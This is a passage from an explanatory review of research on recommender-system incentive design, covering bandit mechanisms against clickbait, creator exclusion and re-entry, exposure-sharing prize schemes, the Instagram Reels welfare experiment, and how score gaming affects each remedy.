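As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose PunishHedge, which keeps the slow learning rate and permanently drops any creator who makes an item below a quality threshold.

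How high can the threshold be? Suppose P creators share the exposure equally, so each earns 1/P per round, and meeting the threshold costs k per round. A creator who stops trying saves k at once, and the platform still shows her in that round because it hasn't yet seen the bad item. After that she gets nothing. Staying is worth (1/P − k)/(1 − d) and quitting is worth 1/P, so she stays if

k < d/P.

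With two creators, d = 0.9 and quadratic costs, k can be almost 0.45, which corresponds to a quality of 0.67. Hu and colleagues prove that if the threshold is just below this level and the game is long enough, the only equilibrium is for every creator to meet it exactly in every round but the last. Quality in round 10,000 is then 0.67 instead of 0.011.

No creator exceeds the threshold, because the learning rate is still too low to reward extra quality. The platform therefore has to set the threshold correctly, but the right level depends on things it can't easily observe. If it assumes that d is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, creators will bear a cost of only 0.35, and at least one of the two will take a round of free exposure and accept being dropped. A creator for whom quality takes twice the effort would also be dropped. Hu and colleagues leave the case of creators with different costs for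 future work.

More competitors also mean lower quality, because each has less exposure to lose. With ten creators, the threshold can't go above 0.3. If the platform instead reserves all the exposure for one creator as long as she meets her target, she will accept a cost of almost 0.9, which corresponds to a quality of 0.95. A second algorithm, PunishUserUtility, therefore gives each creator her own target and sends users to the active creator whose target suits them best.

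Separate targets also let creators specialise. Suppose half of users care only about sport and half only about travel, and a fifty-fifty mixture is worth 71% of its quality to each group. If both creators have to make the mixture, users get 0.67 × 0.71 = 0.47. If each covers one subject for her own half of the audience, users get 0.67. One generalist serving everybody would do equally well when cost is quadratic in quality, and better if the two groups share any interests. Specialists are better for users if cost rises more steeply than the square of quality.

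All these guarantees assume that the platform sees the quality of every item, including those it showed to nobody. Hu and colleagues call the extension to ordinary feedback an open question and acknowledge that a platform may have to infer what users got from clicks, likes and comments. That would bring back the problem with engagement, because if the threshold applied to quality plus gaming, creators would meet it with whichever took less effort.

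### When creators choose how enticing to be

Hu and colleagues let quality vary and leave out clickbait. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) includes clickbait and holds quality fixed. Each creator in its "strategic click-bandit" has one item with a post-click value, v, which is what the item is worth to the user after opening it. She chooses only the click rate, r, the probability that a user who sees the item will click, much as an Airbnb host can't change the flat but can choose the photographs. A higher click rate takes her no extra effort, and she wants as many clicks as possible.

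The platform announces its algorithm, and the creators then set their click rates once, before the first round. In each round the platform shows one item. If the user clicks, the creator earns 1 and the platform gets a noisy reading of v. If the user doesn't click, the platform learns nothing new about v.

The results hold for a broad class of platform goals. The running example is

platform's payoff = r·v − λ(r − v)².

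The platform's objective is the value that clicks deliver minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for a mismatch between what the headline promises and what the item is worth. The platform's best click rate is v × (1 + 1/(2λ)), where v is the item's worth.

Take an item with v = 0.75 and a penalty weight of 5. The desired click rate is 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825, so the platform likes a little salesmanship. Its payoff at three click rates is:

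| Click rate | Value from clicks | Mismatch penalty | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (equal to the value) | 0.563 | 0 | 0.563 |
| 0.825 (desired) | 0.619 | 0.028 | 0.591 |
| 1 (full clickbait) | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.438 |

The desired click rate reflects the platform's goal, which may not match the user's, so the approach protects users only as far as the platform wants to discourage clickbait. With λ = 1, for example, the platform would want a click rate of 1 from this item, and an algorithm built to enforce that rate would penalise a modest headline.

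### Why knowing everything isn't enough

If the platform knows every item's value and always shows the best one, the creator of that item can't lose her place. She therefore sets her click rate to 1, and the platform gets 0.438 per showing instead of 0.591.

A platform that also knows the click rates shows the item that gives it the highest payoff, but this helps only a little. Suppose the runner-up has a value of 0.725. The most it can offer the platform is 0.552, at the click rate the platform wants for that item. The best creator needs only to match that payoff, so she can raise her click rate from 0.825 to 0.913. The platform then loses 0.039 per showing, or about 1,900 over 50,000 rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both of these platforms have linear regret in every equilibrium, as long as one item is better than all the others and full clickbait would reduce the platform's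 payoff.

The loss depends on the gap between the two leading items. If two creators had items worth 0.75, each would lose her place by exaggerating more than the other, and competition would push both to 0.825. The platform in these examples has enough information, but creators face no threat of a penalty because it keeps showing the best item whatever its creator does.

### How UCB-S works

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, UCB with Screening or UCB-S, supplies the threat while the platform is still learning both numbers. In each round it does the following:

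1. Among the items still in play, it shows the one with the highest optimistic estimate of post-click value. Clicks don't count towards this ranking.
2. It updates the item's average click rate and, if the user clicked, its average value. Around each average it puts a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of showings for the click rate and the number of clicks for the value.
3. It works out the desired click rate for every value inside the margin. If even the lowest plausible click rate is above all of these, or the highest is below all of them, it drops the item permanently.
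4. If it has dropped every item, it shows them all at random for the remaining rounds.

Suppose T is 50,000 and the item with v = 0.75 uses full clickbait. After 100 showings, the margins are 0.47, too wide to show that the click rate exceeds the desired rate. After about 3,100 showings, the margins are 0.083, so the click rate is at least 0.917 and the value is at most 0.833. The desired click rate for a value of 0.833 is 0.917, so from that point the mismatch is established and the system removes the item.

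Smaller exaggerations take much longer to prove, because halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of showings needed. The platform needs about 18,000 showings to prove exaggeration at a click rate of 0.9, and more than 50,000 at 0.87 or below. A creator whose item appears in only a quarter of the rounds could go to about 0.91 without being caught. Creators therefore have less room to exaggerate when the platform shows their items often.

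Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no creator goes below the desired click rate in equilibrium. A low click rate keeps the platform from learning that a creator's item is poor, but it also delays her own clicks.

Their main theorem says that in every equilibrium, the best creator's click rate exceeds the desired rate by at most √(K/T), up to constants and a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of items. Creators with worse items may exaggerate in proportion to how far their value falls short of the best, but they do little damage because the platform soon learns to show them rarely. Total regret grows like √(KT), again up to a logarithmic factor.

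They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) for every platform goal and set of items. The same limit applies to ordinary bandits, whose items don't respond to incentives, so dealing with strategic creators adds little to the unavoidable regret. These theorems describe how regret grows, but they don't show how large it would be for a particular platform.

### Four simulated creators

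Kleine Buening and colleagues then simulated four creators whose items had values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, with the penalty weight of 5. Each creator started with a click rate of 1 and, rather than calculating an equilibrium, adjusted it after every 50,000 rounds of UCB-S in whichever direction would bring more clicks. Each creator made 20 adjustments, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

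The best creator ended up close to her desired click rate of 0.825. The other three stayed above theirs, by more for worse items, as the theorem predicts. Starting from click rates of 0 or 0.5 gave similar results. Under a standard UCB algorithm, all four creators kept their click rates close to 1 and the platform's regret remained high.

At first, though, UCB-S did worse than standard UCB. With all four creators using full clickbait, the margins above imply that UCB-S drops the last of them after roughly 8,700 rounds, then shows baited items at random for the other four-fifths of the run. The threat of being dropped helped only after creators had adjusted.

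The creators could adjust because exclusion in the simulation lasted only until the end of each 50,000-round run. Creators who lost clicks in one run learned to behave better in the next. The theory instead assumes that creators work out the consequences in advance and set their click rates once. The simulation suggests that they could also learn from experience if the platform let them back in. It is weaker evidence about whether real users and creators fit the model, since the simulated ones were built to follow it.

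### Does exclusion have to be permanent?

Lasting exclusion hurts the platform too. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024), Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues call the threat of it a "grim trigger", the game theory term for answering one betrayal by never cooperating again, and describe it as mutually destructive. Creators in the paper misreport their items' features, as a seller might mislabel a product to appear in more searches. The platform compares its actual results with those it would expect from the reported features, and drops a creator when the gap is too large to be chance.

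Part of the regret comes from creators who exploit the leeway that uncertainty gives them, and this part grows like √(KT). The rest arises because the platform has committed to exclusion and may have dropped the item that would suit the next user best. The proven worst-case bound on this second part is K² times as large, or 25 times with five creators, though the researchers believe the true figure is much lower. The mechanism also did worse than a standard algorithm with no defences when the simulated creators were all truthful.

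Excluding a creator can lower the platform's own payoff, which gives it a reason not to follow through. In the earlier example, suppose UCB-S catches the best creator with a click rate of 0.9. Her item still gives the platform 0.563 per showing, while the runner-up's gives at most 0.552. A platform that looked only at the next round would keep her, and if creators expect that, they have no reason to limit their clickbait. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming the platform announces its algorithm and sticks to it.

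A shorter ban would be easier to carry out, and in Hu and colleagues' model it would work almost as well. Suppose that the platform hides an offender for a fixed number of rounds and then takes her back. With two creators, d = 0.9 and quadratic costs, the highest quality that the threat can sustain is:

| Length of ban | Highest sustainable quality |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.49 |
| 5 rounds | 0.63 |
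| 10 rounds | 0.65 |
| Permanent | 0.67 |

An impatient creator cares little about what happens after ten rounds, so a permanent ban deters them almost no more than a ten-round ban. This depends on the platform noticing a bad item at once. If it needs thousands of showings to establish that an item is clickbait, as with UCB-S, the creator collects extra clicks in the meantime, and a short ban may not outweigh them.

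### Wrongful removal

In theory, the ranking systems in both papers by Kleine Buening and colleagues give creators strong protection. If a creator does exactly what the platform wants, the probability that she loses her place by mistake is at most 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. For 50,000 rounds, that is at most one in 2.5 billion.

This guarantee covers random variation but not systematic measurement error. Suppose the platform systematically underestimates the post-click value of one kind of item, so that documentaries worth 0.75 score 0.6. The desired click rate for a score of 0.6 is 0.66, so an honest creator with a click rate of 0.825 would look like a clickbaiter. UCB-S would drop her after about 3,900 showings, not much later than it drops a full clickbaiter. More data would only make the platform more confident in the wrong conclusion.

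A ranking system can also judge creators against one another. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a creator's items should deliver from the results of other creators' items with similar features, and drops her if her own results fall too far short. She can't influence this benchmark, and if everyone is truthful, the method will very probably never remove anybody. But a creator with an unusual subject may have no one to be compared with, and the paper shows that detection can then fail.

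*MESHA* (2026), which studies the related problem of identifying the single best item when creators misreport, argues that the guarantees for both methods rest on strict assumptions. For instance, the benchmark in *COBRA* may fail when several creators misreport at the same time, as one would expect on a platform where creators gain from misreporting.

### Measuring value after the click

UCB-S measures post-click value after every click. A platform that relies on satisfaction surveys would get far fewer measurements. If one viewer in 100 answers, the platform needs about 102,000 showings, instead of 3,100, to prove full clickbait on the item worth 0.75. A run of 50,000 rounds would therefore end before the platform had enough evidence to impose the penalty. Watch time is available for every view, but it can reward content that is hard to stop watching.

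Creators can also manipulate the platform's measure of post-click value. Suppose the owner of the same item begs viewers for good ratings and raises its score from 0.75 to 0.9. Its desired click rate rises to 0.99, so full clickbait becomes practically undetectable. She also gets more exposure, because UCB-S ranks items by this score. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that post-click value is fixed and that the platform measures it correctly on average.

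Their 2024 paper describes a subtler trick. If an item is the best choice for only half of users, its owner can make it look best for all of them by sometimes understating its appeal. The understated rounds bring better results than the platform expected, which offsets the disappointing rounds. The researchers exclude this by assumption and explain that without strong conditions on the noise, the platform couldn't tell such an item from one that is best for everyone.

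### Coming back under a new name

A ban works only if the creator can't open another account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for online communities in general. In its model, strangers meet at random and can cooperate or take advantage of each other. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but changing names is free.

If names were permanent, people could punish those who had misbehaved, and everyone would cooperate. When people can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if it treats all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have built a reputation, because a cheat who starts again then has to go through that treatment. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than this when a few people are malicious or make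 occasional mistakes.

UCB rules, by contrast, assume the best about newcomers. A creator who uses full clickbait under UCB-S gets up to about 3,100 showings before the platform drops her. If she can come back under a new name, she gets up to 3,100 more without ever writing an honest headline. Hierarchical UCB has the same weakness, because it counts a creator with ten accounts as ten creators. Munger's hit-and-run news sites relied on this kind of fresh start.

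The platform could make newcomers wait. In Hu and colleagues' model, a waiting period works like a ban of the same length, so ten rounds of waiting would sustain a quality of 0.65 even if creators could change names freely. But honest beginners would have to wait too. Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which lets the community trust newcomers but shuts out people who would gain little from joining. They prefer to have an intermediary give each person a single pseudonym for each community, unconnected to their real identity, so that members keep their privacy but can't escape a bad record by changing names.

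Large platforms can enforce bans to some extent, and at least one has been softening them. PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators* (2025) reports that in October 2025 YouTube began letting some creators whose channels it had terminated request a new one. According to YouTube, they must wait a year and can appeal the termination in the meantime. Creators terminated for copyright infringement are excluded. Breaking the site's rules is much more serious than writing an exaggerated headline, yet YouTube says some of these creators may deserve a second chance.

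## Rules for sharing exposure and money among creators

Bans and waiting periods determine who may compete, but a platform must also decide how to divide exposure and money among the creators who remain. Economists treat any such rule as a prize scheme, in which the best item wins first prize, the runner-up second prize, and so on. The steepest possible scheme shows users only the top-ranked item. Flatter schemes, which divide the prizes more evenly, change how hard creators work, which subjects they choose and how much they produce.

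### One winner or only one loser

Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study every scheme in which an item's exposure depends only on its rank and the items' total exposure is 1. The two extremes are winner-takes-all and a rule that gives the worst item nothing and shares exposure equally among the rest.

Take three identical creators, and let x be the probability that one creator's item beats any given rival's. She comes first with probability x² and second with probability 2x(1 − x). Her expected exposure is

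x² under winner-takes-all, and

x²/2 + x(1 − x) = x − x²/2 if only the worst item misses out.

Last place earns nothing under either rule, so competition again drives profits to zero, and the cost of an item equals the exposure it can expect. If quality q costs q², for instance, an item's quality is the square root of its expected exposure. In equilibrium every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so averaging over x gives these results:

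| Cost of quality q | Average of all items: winner-takes-all | Average of all items: only worst excluded | Average users see: winner-takes-all | Average users see: only worst excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √q | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| q | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| q² | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Creators spend a total of 1 in every case, but winner-takes-all makes their spending more uneven. When quality q costs q², each further unit of spending buys less quality, so even spending gives higher average quality. When it costs √q, each further unit buys more, so uneven spending gives the higher average. When the cost is linear, the averages are equal.

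The cost curve therefore determines which rule gives the higher average quality across everything creators make, but it doesn't affect which rule is better for users, because winner-takes-all shows them only the best item. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that, among rank-based rules, winner-takes-all maximizes the quality users see for any number of creators and any cost of the form q^c.

The conflict between raising average quality and raising the quality users see grows with the number of creators. With 100 creators and a cost of q², excluding only the worst item raises average quality from 0.02 to 0.10 but lowers the quality users see from 0.67 to 0.10. A platform might still care about the average if users browse widely or judge the site by its worst pages. For a platform that values both, Golrezaei and colleagues prove that the best scheme gives no exposure to last place, equal exposure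 to everyone in the middle, and at least as much to first place as to each creator in the middle.

*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* proves separately that excluding only the worst item maximises average quality when each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. It also shows why a newcomer struggles in an established winner-takes-all market. With three incumbents, an item that beats each rival 90% of the time costs 81% of the reward. An incumbent breaks even with that item because she beats both her rivals 81% of the time. A newcomer has to beat all three incumbents, which happens only 73% of the time, so she would lose money at that quality or any other. This barrier keeps a fixed reward from being split among ever more creators, but it also protects the incumbents.

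### Crowding into popular subjects

Prize schemes also affect which subjects creators cover. In one example, there are ten creators, 100 sports fans and nine groups of nine fans, each group interested in a different subject. Each fan gets a benefit of 1 from an item on her subject and nothing from any other. If creators earn whatever benefit they deliver and all ten cover sport, each earns 10. Any one of them would earn only 9 by switching, so nobody does. Users get a total benefit of 100, but would get 181 if one creator covered each subject.

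With more creators and proportionally smaller niches, the loss approaches the limit of one half that Yao and colleagues proved for top-K recommendation, where the platform offers each user the K best-matching items. Their bound depends on K and on ν, which measures how unpredictably users choose. The best achievable total benefit is less than 1 + 1/C times what users get in equilibrium, where

C = (B + 1)·ln(B + K) / [(B + K)·(ln(B + K) − ln K)] and B = e^(1/ν) − 1.

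Match scores run from 0 to 1. At ν = 0.1, the random part of a user's taste has a standard deviation of 0.13, and at ν = 0.5 it has one of 0.64. The formula guarantees users at least these shares of the best achievable benefit:

| | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.1 | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| ν = 0.5 | 50% | 66% | 77% |

A longer list helps because a fifth sports item can still add something if the user's mood varies. When choices are nearly predictable, however, only a very long list improves the guarantee much. Yao and colleagues also construct markets that come close to the bound, so no proof could improve it by much. In their simulations with two to five creators and ν = 0.1, users in the worst markets kept between 58% and 78% of the best achievable benefit.

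They present the bound as a defence of top-K recommendation because it limits how much better any other rule with K slots can do. But at K = 20 and ν = 0.5, their formula still allows another rule to do better by up to 29% of the best achievable benefit.

The guarantee disappears if creators earn a fixed amount per display. Suppose that 1,000 casual users each get a benefit of 0.01 from any mass-market item, while 100 enthusiasts each get a benefit of 1 from an item that only one of five creators can make. If that creator makes a mass-market item instead, she shares the casual users with her four rivals and gets at least 200 displays, twice as many as she would get from the enthusiasts. The total benefit to users is then 10. If her reward equaled the benefit users got from her item, she would serve the enthusiasts, and the total would be 110. As the casual users' benefit shrinks towards zero,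 the ratio between the two totals grows without limit. Yao and colleagues note that platforms use both kinds of reward, and use exposure more often for new creators.

### Paying creators for what they add

All ten creators still covered sport when they were paid for the benefit they delivered. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a property of most reward schemes. Under these schemes, the total paid out for a user never falls when a creator improves her match with that user.

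The proof uses a market with n creators, n + 1 fans of a popular subject, and n − 1 other fans who each want something different. Let M be what a creator earns from one fan whom she serves perfectly and alone. Creators' total earnings from a fan never fall as more of them match that fan, so n creators who all cover the popular subject together earn at least M from each of its fans. Each creator therefore gets at least M(n + 1)/n, which is more than the M she would earn in a niche, so none of them leaves. In a large market, users then get at most K/(K + 1) of the best achievable benefit, where K is the number of top items that matter to them. The loss is at least half when K = 1 and at least a sixth when K = 5.

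Yao and colleagues propose "backward rewarding", under which a creator's pay depends on her rank and on the scores of those below her. In the simplest version, each of the top K creators earns her score minus that of the item in position K + 1. With K = 1, two equally good sports creators earn nothing, since neither outscores the other. One of them gains by moving to a subject nobody covers, and the ten creators end up covering all ten subjects, which gives users the full 181.

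If the platform knows how much attention users give each position in the list, it can pay each creator exactly what users would lose if her item disappeared. When she changes her content, her profit then changes by the same amount as total welfare, which Yao and colleagues define as users' benefit minus creators' costs. The strategies that maximise welfare are therefore an equilibrium, and creators who keep making small profitable changes raise welfare at every step.

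Creators can still stop at an equilibrium that is only locally best. Yao and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is optimal in markets like the one above, but not in general. Creators may also object that their pay falls when a rival improves.

Welfare in this sense can be high even when quality is low. With two creators, K = 1, a cost of q² and users whose benefit equals quality, the backward rule leads one creator to make an item of quality 0.5 and the other to make nothing. Under winner-takes-all with a prize of 1, the user would see an average quality of 0.8, but the two creators would together spend 1 to produce it. The backward rule avoids this wasteful competition, but it also removes most of the incentive to make high-quality items.

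### A live test on Instagram

Creators may not know which audiences are short of content, even if serving them would be profitable. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, assume that creators change their content in small steps and keep the changes that increase their rewards. In one simulation with five users and five creators, two creators stayed near the user with the most typical tastes, and a third settled between two other users, satisfying neither. When the platform halved the reward for serving the typical user, the creators spread out to serve all five users.

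One general method gives each group of users a weight and lowers the weights of groups that are already well served. The platform can use the weights to adjust creators' pay or to let more items compete for users in high-weight groups.

A three-week experiment on Instagram Reels tested the second version. The test and control groups each contained a random 3% of creators and 3% of users, and users saw only items by creators in their own group. This separation gave creators a reason to respond to the new rule, which they usually lack in experiments on feeds. Instagram normally considers a new video only for users for whom it ranks in the top 1% by predicted relevance. In the test group, the cut-off varied with the weight of the user's group, and for the highest weights it included 90% of new videos. The system updated the weights daily, using changes in likes per view.

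| Outcome | Change against control |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new content | +0.76% |
| Views of content less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics seen per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The gains for users are small but statistically significant. They are encouraging because loosening the relevance cut-off usually lowers satisfaction, but here both satisfaction and views of new content rose.

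Yao and colleagues conclude that many creators made more content for niche audiences, but they report no measure of what creators made. The users' gains could come entirely from showing the same videos to different people. The best sign that creators responded is that activity among the more popular ones changed by −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48% in successive weeks, a short trend from a low base. The test also uses likes per view as its measure of users' benefit, so it can't show whether users were better off in other ways.

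### Better matching and less content

Exposure rules also affect how much creators produce. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) model creators who stick to one subject and one level of quality and choose only how many items to make. The model takes its name from Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed firms that compete by choosing quantities. A creator's share of a user's views is proportional to

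(number of items) × e^(precision × match score).

With a precision of zero, the platform spreads views evenly over all items. As precision rises, the views go increasingly to the best match.

In an example with one user, two creators with match scores of 1 and 0 compete for views worth 1 in total, and each pays 1 per item produced. In equilibrium, both produce the same fraction of an item. If p is the share of views that goes to the better match, the user's satisfaction is p and total output is 2p(1 − p).

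| Precision | User's satisfaction | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Once match scores largely decide who gets the views, creators produce less because extra items gain them little. The better-matched creator keeps its views with only a few items, and the other can't catch up by making more. Yao and colleagues prove, for a single type of user, that satisfaction always rises with precision and that output falls once precision is high enough. They also cite a field experiment on a video-sharing network in which recommending popular content increased viewing but reduced production.

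If a platform values a unit of output as much as a unit of satisfaction, the best p in the example is 0.75. In the paper's simulations, which gave output half the weight of satisfaction, tuning the precision raised the combined measure by more than 20% over near-exact matching. The best precision was lower for users who liked many things, since a looser match lowers their satisfaction only slightly.

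The platform has to judge how much weight output deserves. In the model, users are equally satisfied if every creator halves her output, so the benefit of volume comes entirely from that weight. The case for giving output weight is strongest where content is scarce or goes stale quickly. It is much weaker where creators can make several videos a day with AI, as Zou and Xu described.

### A platform that lives on advertising

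Most of the models so far are about what a platform could do for users. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that maximises advertising revenue. The platform observes quality, which is a creator's ability multiplied by her effort. Creators value attention from anyone, but viewers benefit only from items on their own topic. Each item or advertisement takes some of a viewer's time, and viewers leave if the feed as a whole isn't worth their time.

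Suppose there are four equally popular topics, effort e costs e², a unit of attention is worth 1 to a creator, and each item costs a viewer 0.1 in time. The formulas that Chen and colleagues derive then sort creators by ability:

| Creator's ability | Who sees her work |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Nobody |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Viewers interested in her topic |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Those viewers and some others |
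| 0.8 and above | Everyone |

In Chen and colleagues' explanation for viral content, the platform shows some videos to people who don't care about them because it rewards creators with attention. For example, a creator with ability 0.6 who reached only the interested quarter of viewers would exert an effort of 0.5 and make a video of quality 0.30. The platform instead shows her work to 56% of viewers and requires an effort of 0.75, which raises quality to 0.45. Averaged over all viewers, the gain from better quality is 0.0375 and the loss from extra viewing time is 0.031. This net gain lets the platform insert more advertisements before anyone leaves.

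A platform that can pay creators money shows no irrelevant content if a unit of attention earns more from advertising than it is worth to creators. Otherwise, the platform uses up the attention available for irrelevant content before paying any money, and it pays only the most able creators.

The revenue-maximising feed leaves both creators and viewers no better off than if they had stayed away. How far it is from the welfare-maximising feed depends on the weight given to each group. In the example, if viewers' benefit counts at least 20 times as much as creators', the welfare-maximising feed is the revenue-maximising one without advertisements. If it counts between 10 and 20 times as much, the welfare-maximising feed also admits some less able creators and requires less effort from others. With equal weights, it shows every item to every viewer, because each view gives the creator 1 and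 takes only 0.1 from the viewer.

This last result shows how much the benchmark depends on counting the pleasure creators get from being seen. People who think platforms take up too much of users' time are unlikely to accept that benchmark as an ideal, so the finding that low-ability creators work too hard is less secure than the finding that viewers see too many advertisements.

### Which models equate engagement with benefit

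In five of these models, the score that determines creators' rewards is also the user's benefit:

| Model | What earns a reward | What benefits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | Quality | Quality |
| Top-K bound | User's enjoyment, as engagement | The same |
| Backward rewards | Match score | The same |
| Instagram weights | Match score, measured by likes | The same |
| Precision and output | Views, divided by match score | Match score |
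| Advertising platform | Quality | Quality on the viewer's topic, minus time |
| Estimated tastes | Estimated match score | True match score |

The advertising model separates attention from benefit, but it assumes that the platform observes quality perfectly. The last row covers *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025), in which the platform estimates each user's tastes from noisy data. The platform can steady these estimates by shrinking them towards zero, but this distorts them most where data are sparse. Wang and colleagues find that a platform should generally shrink the estimates less when creators respond to them than when content is fixed, because creators build any systematic error into what they make. Creators in this model can tailor their content to a mistaken score, but they can't inflate the score.

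### What gaming does to each remedy

Creators may also be able to raise the score by gaming, as in the model of quality and clickbait. Suppose that in the prize contest users open whatever the platform shows them, gaming takes half as much effort as quality, and a creator's cost is the square of her total effort. Creators then put all their effort into gaming. Users see an average of 1.5 units of gaming under winner-takes-all and 1.25 if the platform excludes only the worst item. Winner-takes-all gave users the best content when creators couldn't game the score, but here it gives them the worst, because it raises the score of what they see more than any other rule does.

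The quality figures for the prize contest stay the same if users can instead refuse a bad item, gaming is free, and tolerance and baseline utility are both 1. But gaming again cancels the user's benefit under both rules in this case.

When engagement scores diverge from user benefit, the top-K bound still limits the loss of total engagement from competition, but not the loss of user benefit. If every creator can make either a plain item or a baited one that scores higher but benefits the user less, all of them choose bait. Total engagement is then as high as possible, so competition causes no loss by the bound's measure, however much benefit users lose. Yao and colleagues list the case where rewards and benefit are only partly aligned as an open question.

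Backward rewards are more exposed to this problem because they align creators' incentives so closely with the score. Paying a creator for what she adds to the score makes gaming it worthwhile whenever gaming takes less effort than quality. In the sports example, the scheme would still spread creators over all ten subjects. That spread would raise users' total benefit from 10 to 18.1 if each baited item gave its reader 0.1, but it would raise total harm by the same amount if each item left its reader worse off by 0.1.

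The Instagram method could misidentify which groups need more content. Users who readily like provocative videos would appear well served and get less weight, while users who refuse to like them would appear neglected. The second group might then see better videos, but it might also see more bait, because a lower relevance cut-off admits more videos of every kind. A weight based on satisfaction surveys would be less vulnerable to this problem but would rely on far less data.

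In the model of precision and output, gaming can make higher precision harm users instead of improving their matches. If one creator earns a score of 1 with bait worth nothing, and another has a score of 0 but makes an item worth 1, the user's benefit is 1 − p. Raising precision from 0 to 3 then lowers that benefit from 0.50 to 0.05. Low precision can also be gamed because it rewards volume, so a creator can gain views by uploading many poor items or near-copies.

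The advertising platform has the strongest reason to fight gaming, because it turns whatever benefit viewers have left, after accounting for their time, into advertising. In the example, the creator with ability 0.6 adds 0.1125 of benefit per viewer and takes up 0.056 in time, which leaves 0.056 for the platform to use. If she met her quality target by gaming alone, viewers would spend the time for no benefit, and the platform would have to cut its advertising to keep them. This incentive works only if viewers notice that the feed has become worse and leave. If they keep scrolling on impulse, or underestimate how much time they will waste, the platform can go on selling advertisements alongside clickbait.
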